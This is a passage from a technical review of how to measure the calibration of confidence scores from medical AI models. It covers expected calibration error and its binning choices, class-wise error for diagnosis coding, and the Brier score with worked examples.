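where $f_c$ is the model's probability for label $c$ and $\pi_c$ is the share of people who chose it. If the model gives the woman's letter 0.9 for heart failure and 0.1 for pneumonia, and the doctors split 0.6 to 0.4, the distance is 0.3. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) takes a related approach, with a version of ECE for labels that are themselves probabilities.

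The main obstacle is the cost of having enough doctors label each case. Even with ten doctors labelling each letter, a true 60–40 split can easily appear as 80–20 or 40–60, and most datasets have far fewer labels per case. In HealthBench, 94% of the cases have judgements from only two physicians.

Test designers also have to decide whether the model should predict what condition the patient has or what doctors would say. If later tests show that 90% of patients with letters like the woman's had heart failure, 0.9 is the right confidence, regardless of how the doctors voted. Scoring against expert opinion makes most sense for questions that only judgement can settle, such as how urgent a referral is.

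### Questions with missing information

Physicians may disagree partly because a case lacks information or is worded unclearly. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28% of HealthBench cases with these problems, compared with 13.4% of cases in which only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the difference suggests that complete case descriptions would reduce disagreement.

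*Mind the Ambiguity*, which appeared in January 2026, examines how missing information affects models. The researchers had a language model rewrite multiple-choice questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedExQA by leaving out details, using vaguer words or adding a mild contradiction. In one example, a 23-year-old who is 22 weeks pregnant and has had burning on urination for a day becomes "a pregnant woman" who "feels pain while urinating". Two people each checked 200 rewritten questions and judged 96% of them ambiguous.

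Four open-weight models answered between 36% and 64% of the vague questions correctly, depending on the model and the question set. The researchers then added a detector that flags vague questions before the model answers. They replaced each flagged question with the original version, to simulate a user supplying the missing details. Accuracy rose by 5 to 18 percentage points, averaging 9.5.

The detector is a linear formula applied to the model's internal activations at the end of the question, and the researchers trained it on only 240 pairs of clear and vague questions. Its AUROC, the chance that it gave a vague question a higher ambiguity score than a clear one, was between 0.89 and 1.00. The probability the model assigned to its own answer did little better than chance at the same task (AUROC 0.48 to 0.64). An ordinary confidence score may therefore barely fall when a question loses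 essential facts.

The detector might do worse with real patients. A language model wrote all the vague questions, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise their style or length. The simulated user also supplied every missing detail at once. Like Monte Carlo dropout, the method requires access to the model's internals, and it does not detect clearly worded questions that are based on false information.

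Vague questions are also a problem for calibration tests because the answer key was written for the original question. Once the details of the pregnancy are removed, another treatment may be just as defensible, but the key would still count it as an error.

### What to score in a written answer

A written answer may contain a diagnosis, a drug, a dose and a warning. The tester can score the answer as a whole, each claim separately, or only the claims that could cause harm.

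An answer might contain ten claims, nine with a 0.99 chance of being correct and one, a dose, with a 0.60 chance. The average is 0.95. If the claims are independent, the chance that the whole answer is free of errors is $0.99^9 \times 0.60$, or 0.55. Scores of 0.95 for the share of correct claims and 0.55 for the whole answer can both be perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't tell from either one that the dose is the claim to check.

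People overlook such errors too. Most of the longer answers that Cecil and Freedman's annotators rated fully accurate had at least one section with an error. A tester who collects only overall ratings will count many flawed answers as correct, which makes an overconfident model look better than it is. Scoring each claim avoids this, but a model will then appear more accurate if it adds more generic advice, such as "see a doctor if it gets worse", because such advice is nearly always right.

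In diagnosis coding, testers similarly choose between scoring each code separately and requiring the whole set of codes to match, a distinction drawn in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026). If a classifier makes 50 independent yes-or-no decisions about a hospital stay and each has a 98% chance of being right, the whole set is right only 36% of the time. When testers score codes separately, the many codes that obviously do not apply dominate the results. Pooling all the codes can also hide severe overconfidence on one code when underconfidence on another cancels it out.

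Results from multiple-choice questions may not carry over to written answers. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from a set of multiple-choice questions, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. A model whose confidence stayed the same would become severely overconfident.

### Weighting errors by harm

Counting errors without grading their severity gives a misspelt drug name the same weight as a tenfold overdose. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Kim, Jeong and colleagues had physicians mark errors in models' answers about published cases and grade the risk from 0 (none) to 5 (catastrophic). Evaluators can use such grades to judge a model that makes ten errors at level 1 safer than one that makes five errors, two of them at level 5. But the scale only ranks errors, so anyone who wants a weighted total must decide how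 many minor errors are as bad as one catastrophic error, and should publish the weights.

Measuring calibration requires a count that treats all errors equally, regardless of harm, because a score of 0.9 refers to the chance that an answer is correct. Harm matters when someone decides how to act on the score. A 2% chance of a fatal dose deserves a check more than a 20% chance of a wrong clinic phone number does. A tester can also count only serious errors and examine whether the score predicts them, but this takes more cases because serious errors are rarer.

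### Keeping test cases separate

Testers need one set of cases for adjusting the scores or choosing a threshold, and another for testing the result. They should split hospital notes by patient, because notes about the same person describe the same history and doctors often copy text from one note to the next. If a note is in the tuning set and a near-copy is in the test set, the model will look better than it would on a new patient. *Multi-Label Classification of Patient Notes a Case Study on ICD Code Assignment* (2017) uses a test set of 2,282 discharge summaries from patients who do not appear in the training data. Testers who combine databases should also check for shared patients, since MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV cover overlapping periods.

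Exam questions are harder to keep separate from training data because they are on the web, and a model may have already seen them with their answers. A model that remembers an answer can be confident and right, so its scores look calibrated, but the same confidence may be unjustified for a new patient. Developers can search their own data for copies. In an audit, *MedPRMBench* (2026) removed nine questions that appeared in both the training and test sets. Outsiders can't run this search on a commercial model whose training data is secret.

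To check whether models had memorized test questions, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed them only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models succeeded on about a quarter of the questions. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. Memorization may explain part of that gap, but a question that is easy to guess from its options may also be easy to answer. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by using questions written after the model's training ended, or recent clinical notes that have never left the hospital.

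### How many errors a test needs

Accurate models make few errors, so testing whether confidence predicts errors can require many cases. At a 5% error rate, 200 cases yield about 10 errors. Suppose a useful confidence score places, on average, half of all errors in the lowest-scoring fifth of cases. With only 10 errors, the number in that fifth could range from two to eight by chance. A score unrelated to errors would place two there on average, so the tester may be unable to tell the two scores apart. With 2,000 cases and about 100 errors, the lowest fifth would usually contain 40 to 60 errors with the useful score and 12 to 28 with the unrelated one.

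Van Calster and colleagues suggest a minimum of 200 events (here, errors) for a precise calibration curve, which would require 4,000 cases at a 5% error rate. Even MedQA's 1,273 test questions are too few. The best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study answered 94.7% of them correctly, leaving only 68 errors each. Twelve of those errors are on questions that all twelve models missed, where the answer key may be wrong. Small samples also tend to inflate the ECE.

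Adding difficult cases produces more errors, but the results may not hold for the ordinary mix of patients. A better way to save effort is to have doctors check every output with a low confidence score and a random sample of those with high scores. If they check one in ten of the high-scoring outputs, each one they check counts ten times in the results.

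## Expected calibration error and the choice of bins

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses a reliability diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the diagram's groups of outputs, or bins, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $B$ is the number of bins, $n_b$ is the number of outputs in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total number of outputs. Within bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of outputs that are correct, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is the average confidence of all outputs.

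Suppose a model answers 1,000 medical questions and uses only four different confidence scores.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| All (average 0.875) | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | | 0.075 |

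The ECE is 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. Average confidence minus accuracy is also 0.075, because the model is overconfident in every bin. The model made 200 errors, compared with the 125 implied by its confidence scores.

ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In the example, 150 of the 200 answers at 0.85 were correct, so the model was overconfident by 0.10 in that bin. If 190 had been correct, it would have been underconfident by 0.10, and the ECE would still be 0.075. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well language models state their confidence, therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. In this example, this difference would fall from 0.075 to 0.035.

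### What a low ECE can hide

If the model gave all 1,000 answers a score of 0.80, its ECE would be 0, but the scores would be as useless for finding errors as the flat scores for the referral letters. Real scores can come close to this. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several kinds of confidence score on the same 842 test questions. With 15 bins, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, and a probe of the models' internal activations had an ECE of 0.050. But the probe separated correct answers from wrong ones better. The stated scores had a low ECE because they stayed near the base rate of 0.28, and in nine of the ten test settings they never rose above 0.50. The gap in ECE also depended on the number of bins. With 10 bins instead of 15, the two ECEs were 0.033 and 0.034.

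Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 190 of the answers at 0.85 are correct. With ten equal bins, the scores of 0.85 and 0.95 fall in separate bins, and the ECE is 0.075. With five, they share a bin with an average confidence of 0.925 and an accuracy of 0.9125, and the ECE drops to 0.035 although the model hasn't changed. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that this makes it hard to tell whether a lower ECE reflects better calibration or more cancellation. Collecting more cases doesn't solve the problem if the bins stay the same. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues proved in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) that with fixed bins and unlimited data, the ECE converges to a value no greater than the true calibration error.

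An ECE can also be misread as an error rate. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* correctly describes an ECE of 0.10 as a gap of 10 percentage points, but then wrongly equates it with "confidently wrong" recommendations in at least one in ten decisions. A model that gives every answer a score of 0.90 and is always right has an ECE of 0.10 but makes no errors. The ECE is also 0.10 if a model gives every answer 0.60 and is right half the time, in which case it makes many errors but none with high confidence. Measuring the rate of confident errors requires choosing a cut-off score and counting the wrong answers at or above it. In the 1,000-answer example, 60 answers (6%) are wrong with a score of 0.95, and 110 (11%) are wrong with a score of 0.85 or more.

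### Small samples make calibrated models look miscalibrated

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers a score of 0.80. On average 16 of them will be correct, but the chance of exactly 16 is only 22%. With 15 or 17 correct, the gap between the score and the fraction correct is 0.05, and with 14 or 18 it is 0.10. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. The average gap is 0.07, so a test with bins like this one will show an ECE of about 0.07 when the true calibration error is 0. With 200 answers per bin the ECE falls to about 0.02, and with 2,000 to about 0.007.

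Some medical tests have so few questions that chance alone can give a perfectly calibrated model a noticeable ECE. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* used 100 questions per specialty. If 100 answers each have a 90% chance of being correct and fall evenly into five bins, a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of about 0.05 on average. The study's best-calibrated specialty had an ECE of 0.041.

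Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulated models with a known calibration error to find out how many cases a test needs. With fewer than 500, it could reliably detect only errors above 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000. (They averaged squared gaps and took the square root, so these figures apply only roughly to ordinary ECE.)

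The bias is worst for well-calibrated models. When a model is badly overconfident, chance makes some gaps larger and others smaller, and these changes mostly cancel out. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on repeated samples from a set of sentences that test for gender bias. Its average ECE was 0.263 with 50 sentences and 0.240 with 500, so the small samples inflated it only slightly. But ECE varied much more from one small sample to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.038 at 50 sentences and 0.008 at 500.

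Vaicenavicius and colleagues recommend checking whether chance alone could explain an ECE. The tester keeps the model's scores but replaces the real outcomes with simulated ones, so that an answer with a score of 0.95 counts as correct with a probability of 0.95. Repeating this many times shows what ECEs a perfectly calibrated model with these scores would get. The full method also redraws the scores from the original set. For the 1,000 answers above, the average simulated ECE would be about 0.016, so the observed 0.075 is clear evidence of miscalibration. With only 50 answers in the same proportions, the average would be 0.07, so chance alone could explain an observed 0.075.

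Ranking models by ECE alone can mislead, because chance inflates ECE more for some models than for others. With 20 answers per bin, a calibrated model has an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.04 if its scores are 0.95 and 0.09 if they are 0.60. A model that gives lower scores because its questions are harder can therefore have a higher ECE even if it is no worse calibrated.

Another remedy is to estimate how much of the error comes from chance and subtract it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) analyses a version of this for squared gaps. The ordinary estimate requires a number of cases that grows in proportion to the number of bins, while the corrected estimate requires a number that grows with the square root of the number of bins. Going from 10 bins to 40 would take about four times as many cases with the ordinary estimate and twice as many with the corrected one.

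### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Researchers most often divide the scale from 0 to 1 into 10 or 15 bins of equal width. Most models give high scores to most of their outputs, so the lower bins hold few cases and, as Nixon and colleagues note, the top one or two bins usually determine the ECE. Using more bins reduces the cancellation of overconfidence and underconfidence within the top bins but leaves even fewer cases in the lower ones.

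To make equal-count bins, the tester sorts the outputs by confidence and divides them into groups of the same size, so the bins are narrow where scores are common and wide where they are rare. In simulations based on ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues found that these bins consistently gave less biased results than equal-width bins, and that the best number of bins grew with the number of cases. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives a formula for the number of bins that minimises a bound on the bias.

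Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a rule, ECE-sweep, that uses the data to choose the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until a bin with higher confidence has lower accuracy than the one below it, then uses the last number before that happened. They tested whether ECE-sweep could identify which of three correction methods worked best for each of the ten classifiers. It picked the right method for seven, and ordinary ECE did so for three. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the rule for language models. The rule assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises, which Roelofs and colleagues justify by the way classifiers learn their probabilities. That argument doesn't apply to stated confidence, because a model writes those numbers as text.

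Stated confidence causes a further problem because models use few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's scores on general-knowledge questions were mostly numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, and that its ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. A score of 90 lies on the border between two of ten equal-width bins, so the result can depend on which bin the software puts it in. Equal-count bins don't solve this problem. In the 1,000-answer example, four bins of 250 would split the 600 answers at 0.95 among three bins, and the order of the file might determine which bin each of those answers went into.

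The simplest solution is to give each common score its own bin, as the table above does, and merge only the rare ones. When there are many different scores, a tester can avoid bin borders by estimating accuracy at each score from outputs with nearby scores, giving closer ones more weight. *ConfidenceBench* reports such a smoothed ECE alongside the ordinary one. The tester still has to decide how close a score must be to count as nearby. In the main simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, an earlier smoothing method had a much larger bias than any of the binned methods.

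### Checking each diagnosis separately

Ordinary ECE uses only the probability of the label the model chose. A classifier might give one patient a probability of 0.90 for heart failure and 0.10 for pneumonia, and another patient 0.90 for heart failure and 0.10 for a clot in the lung. ECE does not distinguish between these two predictions, although a doctor would probably want different tests to rule out pneumonia than to rule out a clot.

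Class-wise ECE covers the probability of every label. The tester bins the probabilities for each label separately, computes an ECE for it, and averages over the $K$ labels:

$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{\text{ECE}_1 + \dots + \text{ECE}_K}{K}, \qquad \text{ECE}_k = \sum_{b} \frac{n_{bk}}{N}\,\bigl|a_{bk}-q_{bk}\bigr|$$

Here $n_{bk}$ is the number of cases in bin $b$ for label $k$, $a_{bk}$ is the share of those cases whose true label is $k$, and $q_{bk}$ is the average probability the model gave to $k$. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.10 in each of 200 letters, about 20 of the patients should have pneumonia.

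The version with equal-count bins is adaptive calibration error (ACE), which Nixon and colleagues define as

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k}\sum_{b}\bigl|a_{bk}-q_{bk}\bigr|,$$

where $R$ is the number of bins per label. The bins need no weights because they are all the same size.

The choice between ordinary and class-wise ECE can change how well calibrated a model appears. Nixon and colleagues corrected the scores of an image classifier by replacing each one with the accuracy of its bin. Ordinary ECE fell 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015. Class-wise ECE fell only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181, because most of the error on individual labels remained.

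### When almost every label is a "no"

Assigning diagnosis codes is the hardest case for these measures. The version of MIMIC-III that Henning and colleagues used has 8,930 diagnosis and procedure codes. An average hospital stay has 16 of them, so the correct decision is "no" for 99.8% of the codes.

A classifier can easily get a low class-wise ECE on rare codes. If a code applies to one stay in 1,000, a classifier that always gives it a probability of 0 will have an ECE of 0.001 for that code, but will miss every stay it applies to. Gomes, Coutinho and Martins (2024), in *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings*, report results that fit this pattern. They measured class-wise ECE with 20 bins on a version of MIMIC-III with 3,681 codes. Their best-calibrated model had an average ECE of 0.0014 overall, 0.0002 for the rarest tenth of codes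 and 0.0068 for the most common tenth. On the rarest tenth, a baseline that read only about the first page of each document had an even lower average, 0.00009, although it was much worse at assigning codes overall.

One way around the problem is to check only the labels with the highest probabilities, as Ullah and Zhang (2024) propose in *Labels in Extremes* for tasks with huge numbers of labels. For a classifier of European Union legal documents, the calibration error was 0.05 percentage points over all labels but 9.25 over the top five labels for each document.

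However, a classifier can be calibrated on every label and still fail this test. Suppose two kinds of hospital note are equally common. The classifier gives code A a probability of 0.7 on both kinds, and the code applies to 80% of the first kind and 60% of the second, so 0.7 is right on average. It gives code B a probability of 0.9 on the first kind and 0.4 on the second, and both are correct. If the tester checks only the top code for each note, code A is checked only on the second kind, where 0.7 is too high because the code applies to 60% of notes.

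Henning and colleagues also object that the number of codes per stay varies widely (standard deviation 8), so any fixed number of top codes will leave out relevant ones for some patients or include many irrelevant ones for others. They add that putting the top codes into shared bins lets errors on different codes cancel, just as pooling all the codes does.

### Separate bins for "yes" and "no"

Henning and colleagues instead measure each code separately and change how they draw the bins. With equal-width bins, nearly all the probabilities for a typical code fall into the lowest bin, and the others hold a handful of notes each. With equal-count bins, nine out of ten may contain only probabilities near 0, while the last combines everything from doubtful to near-certain cases. Under this scheme, the measured error on MIMIC-III rose with the frequency of the code, which made the classifier look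 best calibrated on the rarest codes.

Their method first splits the notes by the classifier's decision: "yes" if the probability of the code is at least 0.5, and "no" otherwise. It then makes up to five equal-count bins for each group, with at least five notes per bin. If one group is too small for this, the method uses fewer bins, and if the classifier never assigns the code, all ten bins go to the "no" decisions. The overall measure is

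$$\text{ECE}_{\text{ML}} = \frac{E_1 + \dots + E_C}{C}, \qquad E_c = \frac{1}{M_c}\sum_{m}\bigl|a_{cm}-q_{cm}\bigr|,$$

where $C$ is the number of codes, $E_c$ the error for code $c$, $M_c$ its number of bins, $a_{cm}$ the share of notes in bin $m$ that have the code, and $q_{cm}$ their average predicted probability.

Every bin for a code counts equally, however many notes it holds, whereas ordinary ECE weights bins by size. Suppose a classifier assigns a code to 20 notes with an average probability of 0.80, but the code applies to only 10 of them. For another 1,000 notes, the average probability is 0.02 and the code applies to 10. The gaps between average probability and actual frequency are 0.30 and 0.01. With one bin for each group, weighting by size gives an error of 0.016, and weighting equally gives 0.155. The second figure is much closer to the 0.30 gap a coder would find when checking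 the codes the classifier had assigned. However, it is no longer an average over all decisions, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary ECE.

The new bins were also much more even in size. The table shows the results for the 3,372 test notes from MIMIC-III. Ten bins with equal numbers of notes would hold about 337 each. The table omits empty bins, which only the equal-width scheme produces.

| Notes per bin | Equal-width bins | Separate "yes" and "no" bins |
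|---|---|---|
| Bins with 10 notes or fewer | 46.7% | 2.9% |
| Median | 19 | 337 |
| Average | 1,539 | 379 |
| Standard deviation | 1,672 | 372 |

These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is for the codes that a classifier assigns. Many of the rare codes are never assigned, and each of these has ten well-filled bins of "no" decisions.

The choice of 0.5 as the cut-off also affects the result. If a hospital uses a lower cut-off so that the classifier misses fewer diagnoses, the tester can split the notes at that value to see how reliable the probabilities are for the codes the classifier assigns and for those it leaves off. Henning and colleagues advise against rescaling the probabilities in that case, and say that testers should always compare models at the same cut-off.

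### How training for rare codes affects calibration

Engineers have several ways to stop a classifier from ignoring rare codes. Oversampling repeats training notes with rare codes. Reweighting increases the penalty when the classifier gives a low probability to a code that applies. Both can distort the probabilities. If a code applies to 20% of notes of a certain kind, ordinary training rewards a probability of 0.20. With the penalty for missed codes doubled, the probability with the lowest average penalty is

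$$\frac{2 \times 0.20}{2 \times 0.20 + 0.80} = 0.33.$$

Focal loss multiplies the ordinary penalty by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gave to the correct decision and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma = 1$, a decision at 0.90 keeps 10% of its penalty and one at 0.60 keeps 40%. Training therefore concentrates on decisions where $p$ is low, and pushing a probability from 0.90 towards 1 reduces the loss by less than it would under the ordinary penalty.

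Henning and colleagues tested these methods on MIMIC-III with BiomedBERT, an encoder trained on biomedical text. The table gives ECE$_{\text{ML}}$ in percentage points, averaged over five training runs. Common codes have at least 1,000 training notes, and rare ones fewer than 100.

| Training method | All codes | 144 common codes | 877 medium codes | 7,909 rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.8 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
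| Oversampling | 4.2 | 16.2 | 17.9 | 2.4 |
| Reweighting (double penalty) | 4.6 | 15.5 | 18.5 | 2.9 |
| Focal loss | 3.6 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 2.2 |

Oversampling and reweighting worsened calibration in every group. Two stronger forms of reweighting, which raised the penalty more for rarer codes, pushed the error above 42 points on the development data and made the classifier nearly useless at assigning codes. Henning and colleagues therefore left both out of the final test. Focal loss improved calibration, most clearly on the common codes. Its overall gain of 0.2 points is no larger than the variation between training runs, but the same pattern appeared on a large collection of news articles. There, focal loss reduced the error from 7.8 to 5.4, while the other methods raised it to between 9.0 and 14.8. The ranking of models on the news articles stayed the same when Henning and colleagues varied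 the number of bins and their minimum size.

The average error across all codes is a poor guide to the error on any particular code. Rare codes make up 89% of the list, and their low errors pull down the average, so the new measure corrects for the imbalance within each code but not between codes. Averaging can even reverse a comparison. PLM-ICD, a system designed for coding long hospital notes, had a higher overall error than BiomedBERT with ordinary training (5.9 against 3.8), but a lower error on common codes (9.6 against 14.4) and medium codes (14.5 against 16.3). It was also considerably more accurate. Its higher error on rare codes (4.9 against 2.2) may simply mean that it assigns them more often, since a classifier that never assigns a rare code gets an error near 0.

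Henning and colleagues also compared fine-tuned encoders with two generative models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, but only on 5,000 of the news articles. Without examples in the prompt, the generative models had calibration errors of 20 to 28 points. When the prompt included similar articles with their correct labels, the errors fell to between 8.0 and 9.8, still above the 6.7 of an encoder trained with focal loss. This method might not transfer well to clinical notes. In preliminary tests, when a topic applied to a news article, it was among the labels of the similar articles 88% of the time, averaged across topics. For codes in MIMIC-III notes, the average was 8%.

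## Brier score and AUROC

A constant score can have a perfect ECE and still be useless for finding errors. The Brier score and AUROC both reveal this weakness because they depend on discrimination. The Brier score also depends on calibration, but AUROC does not.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

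Here $c_i$ is the confidence score of answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better, and computing it doesn't require choosing bins. An answer with a confidence score of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum if it is correct and 0.9025 if it is wrong.

In the 1,000-answer example from the previous section, the 600 answers at 0.95 add $540 \times 0.0025 + 60 \times 0.9025 = 55.5$ to the sum of squared errors. The answers at 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60 add 39.5, 26.25 and 26. The total is 147.25, and dividing by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.147. More than a third of the score comes from the 60 wrong answers at 0.95.

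The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave forecasters no incentive to misstate their beliefs. His formula adds up the squared differences between the forecast probability and the result for every possible outcome, so for rain or no rain it gives twice the modern value and runs from 0 to 2. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale.

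The original and modern versions of the Brier score have a fixed ratio only when there are two options. If a model gives four diagnoses probabilities of 0.65, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 and the first is correct, Brier's original formula gives 0.175. The modern formula, applied only to the chosen answer, gives 0.1225. Scores from two papers can be compared directly only if both papers used the same version.

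### Calibration error, resolution and outcome variance

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. With $n_k$ answers at confidence $c_k$, of which a share $a_k$ are correct, and an overall accuracy of $\bar{a}$, the split is

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{outcome variance}}$$

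For the 1,000 answers, this is $0.00675 - 0.0195 + 0.16 = 0.14725$.

The calibration error uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them, so large gaps count for more. The 100 answers at 0.75, where the gap is 0.15, contribute more to it than the 600 answers at 0.95, where the gap is 0.05. (Meteorologists call this part "reliability", which is confusing because lower is better.)

Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level lies from the overall accuracy, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Nearly half of the resolution in the example comes from the 100 answers with a confidence of 0.60, because only 50% of them are correct, compared with 80% overall. If every confidence level had the same accuracy, the resolution would be 0.

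The outcome variance depends only on the model's accuracy. It is highest, at 0.25, when accuracy is 50%, and falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to get the same numbers. Replacing each score with the accuracy at that score, so that 0.95 becomes 0.90, lowers the Brier score from 0.14725 to 0.1405. The drop of 0.00675 is the calibration error, which is how much correcting the scores could improve the Brier score. A constant score of 0.80 would give a Brier score of 0.16. The difference between that and 0.1405 is the resolution, which is the advantage over a constant score that would remain after the correction. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can remove calibration error but cannot add resolution.

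The split is harder to apply to token probabilities because they rarely repeat. If all 1,000 answers had different scores, each group would contain one answer and have an accuracy of 0 or 1, so the resolution would seem perfect. Testers therefore bin the scores first, but Siegert explains that the three parts then describe the bin averages and generally don't add up to the Brier score of the original scores. Taking differences between Brier scores, as above, avoids this mismatch, but the result still depends on how the tester corrects the scores.

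### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best score on average, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives a short proof for the Brier score. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being correct and the model reports $c$, the expected score is

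$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the confidence score, and the squared term is 0 only when $c = q$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the average Brier score is 0.21 at a confidence of 0.70, 0.25 at 0.90 and 0.30 at 1.00.

Squaring is essential because, without it, a model could get a better result by exaggerating its confidence. If its answers are correct 70% of the time, the average distance between confidence and outcome is 0.42 when it reports 0.70 but only 0.30 when it reports 1.00.

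ECE does not reward exaggeration in this way, but it does not reward informative scores either. If a model could tell which of its answers had a 90%, 75%, 60% or 50% chance of being correct, reporting those numbers would give it a true calibration error of 0, the same as the constant score. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the constant score as a way to game ECE, and *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same objection. The constant score even has an advantage in a finite test, because all its answers share one large bin. With 1,000 answers in the proportions of the example, chance alone would give the constant score an average ECE of about 0.010 and the informative scores about 0.019.

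*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) lists expected calibration error (ECE) as strictly proper. The paper defines a strictly proper measure as one that reaches its best expected value only with the correct probabilities. ECE does not meet this definition, because a constant score equal to the overall event rate can also reach the best value.

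Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that calibration measures should not be used to judge a finished system. If one model has a lower ECE and another makes fewer errors, those two figures don't show which model is better overall, whereas a proper score ranks them on a single scale. They would use calibration measures only during development, to decide whether a model's confidence scores need correcting.

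The Brier score is a proper score, and it is proportional to the average loss from using the confidence scores to decide which answers to accept, taken over every possible threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, accepting a wrong answer counts as nine times as bad as rechecking a correct one. At 0.10, the ratio is reversed. The Brier score gives both thresholds equal weight, although few hospitals would ever use 0.10, so the model with the better Brier score may not be the better one at the threshold a clinic needs.

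Van Calster and colleagues prefer to assess calibration and discrimination separately, and find overall scores most useful for comparing models. Separate assessment seems better for medical confidence scores, since the same Brier score can call for different remedies. At 80% accuracy, perfectly calibrated scores with a resolution of 0.01275 would have a Brier score of 0.14725, the same as in the example. Recalibration would improve only the scores in the example, because the others are already calibrated.

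### Comparing tests of different difficulty

A model that is right 80% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.80 has a Brier score of $0.80 \times 0.20 = 0.16$. If it is right 95% of the time and always states 0.95, the score is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$. The second score looks more than three times better only because the questions were easier for the model. In both cases, the model states the same confidence for every answer, so its confidence can't show which answers are wrong.

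The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the model with a constant score equal to its overall accuracy:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}$$

The Brier skill score is 0 for a constant confidence score equal to the model's accuracy, 1 for perfect predictions, and negative for anything worse than the constant. The example has a skill score of $1 - 0.14725/0.16 = 0.08$, and correcting the calibration of its confidence scores would raise this to 0.12. A model with 95% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.06 has a skill score of −0.26, even though its Brier score is much better than the example's 0.147.

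In tests by Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 89% of the US exam questions correctly, so assigning a confidence of 0.89 to every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.098. The Brier score was 0.10 for GPT-4o's stated confidence and 0.09 for its token probabilities. As far as these rounded figures show, the stated confidence was no better than assigning 0.89 to every answer.

Bentegeac and colleagues also interpret a lower Brier score as better calibration, which Hoessly lists as a common misconception. In their own results, token probabilities had a lower Brier score than stated confidence in all nine models, but stated confidence had the lower calibration error in some of the larger ones. In those models, the lower Brier score of token probabilities was probably due to better discrimination.

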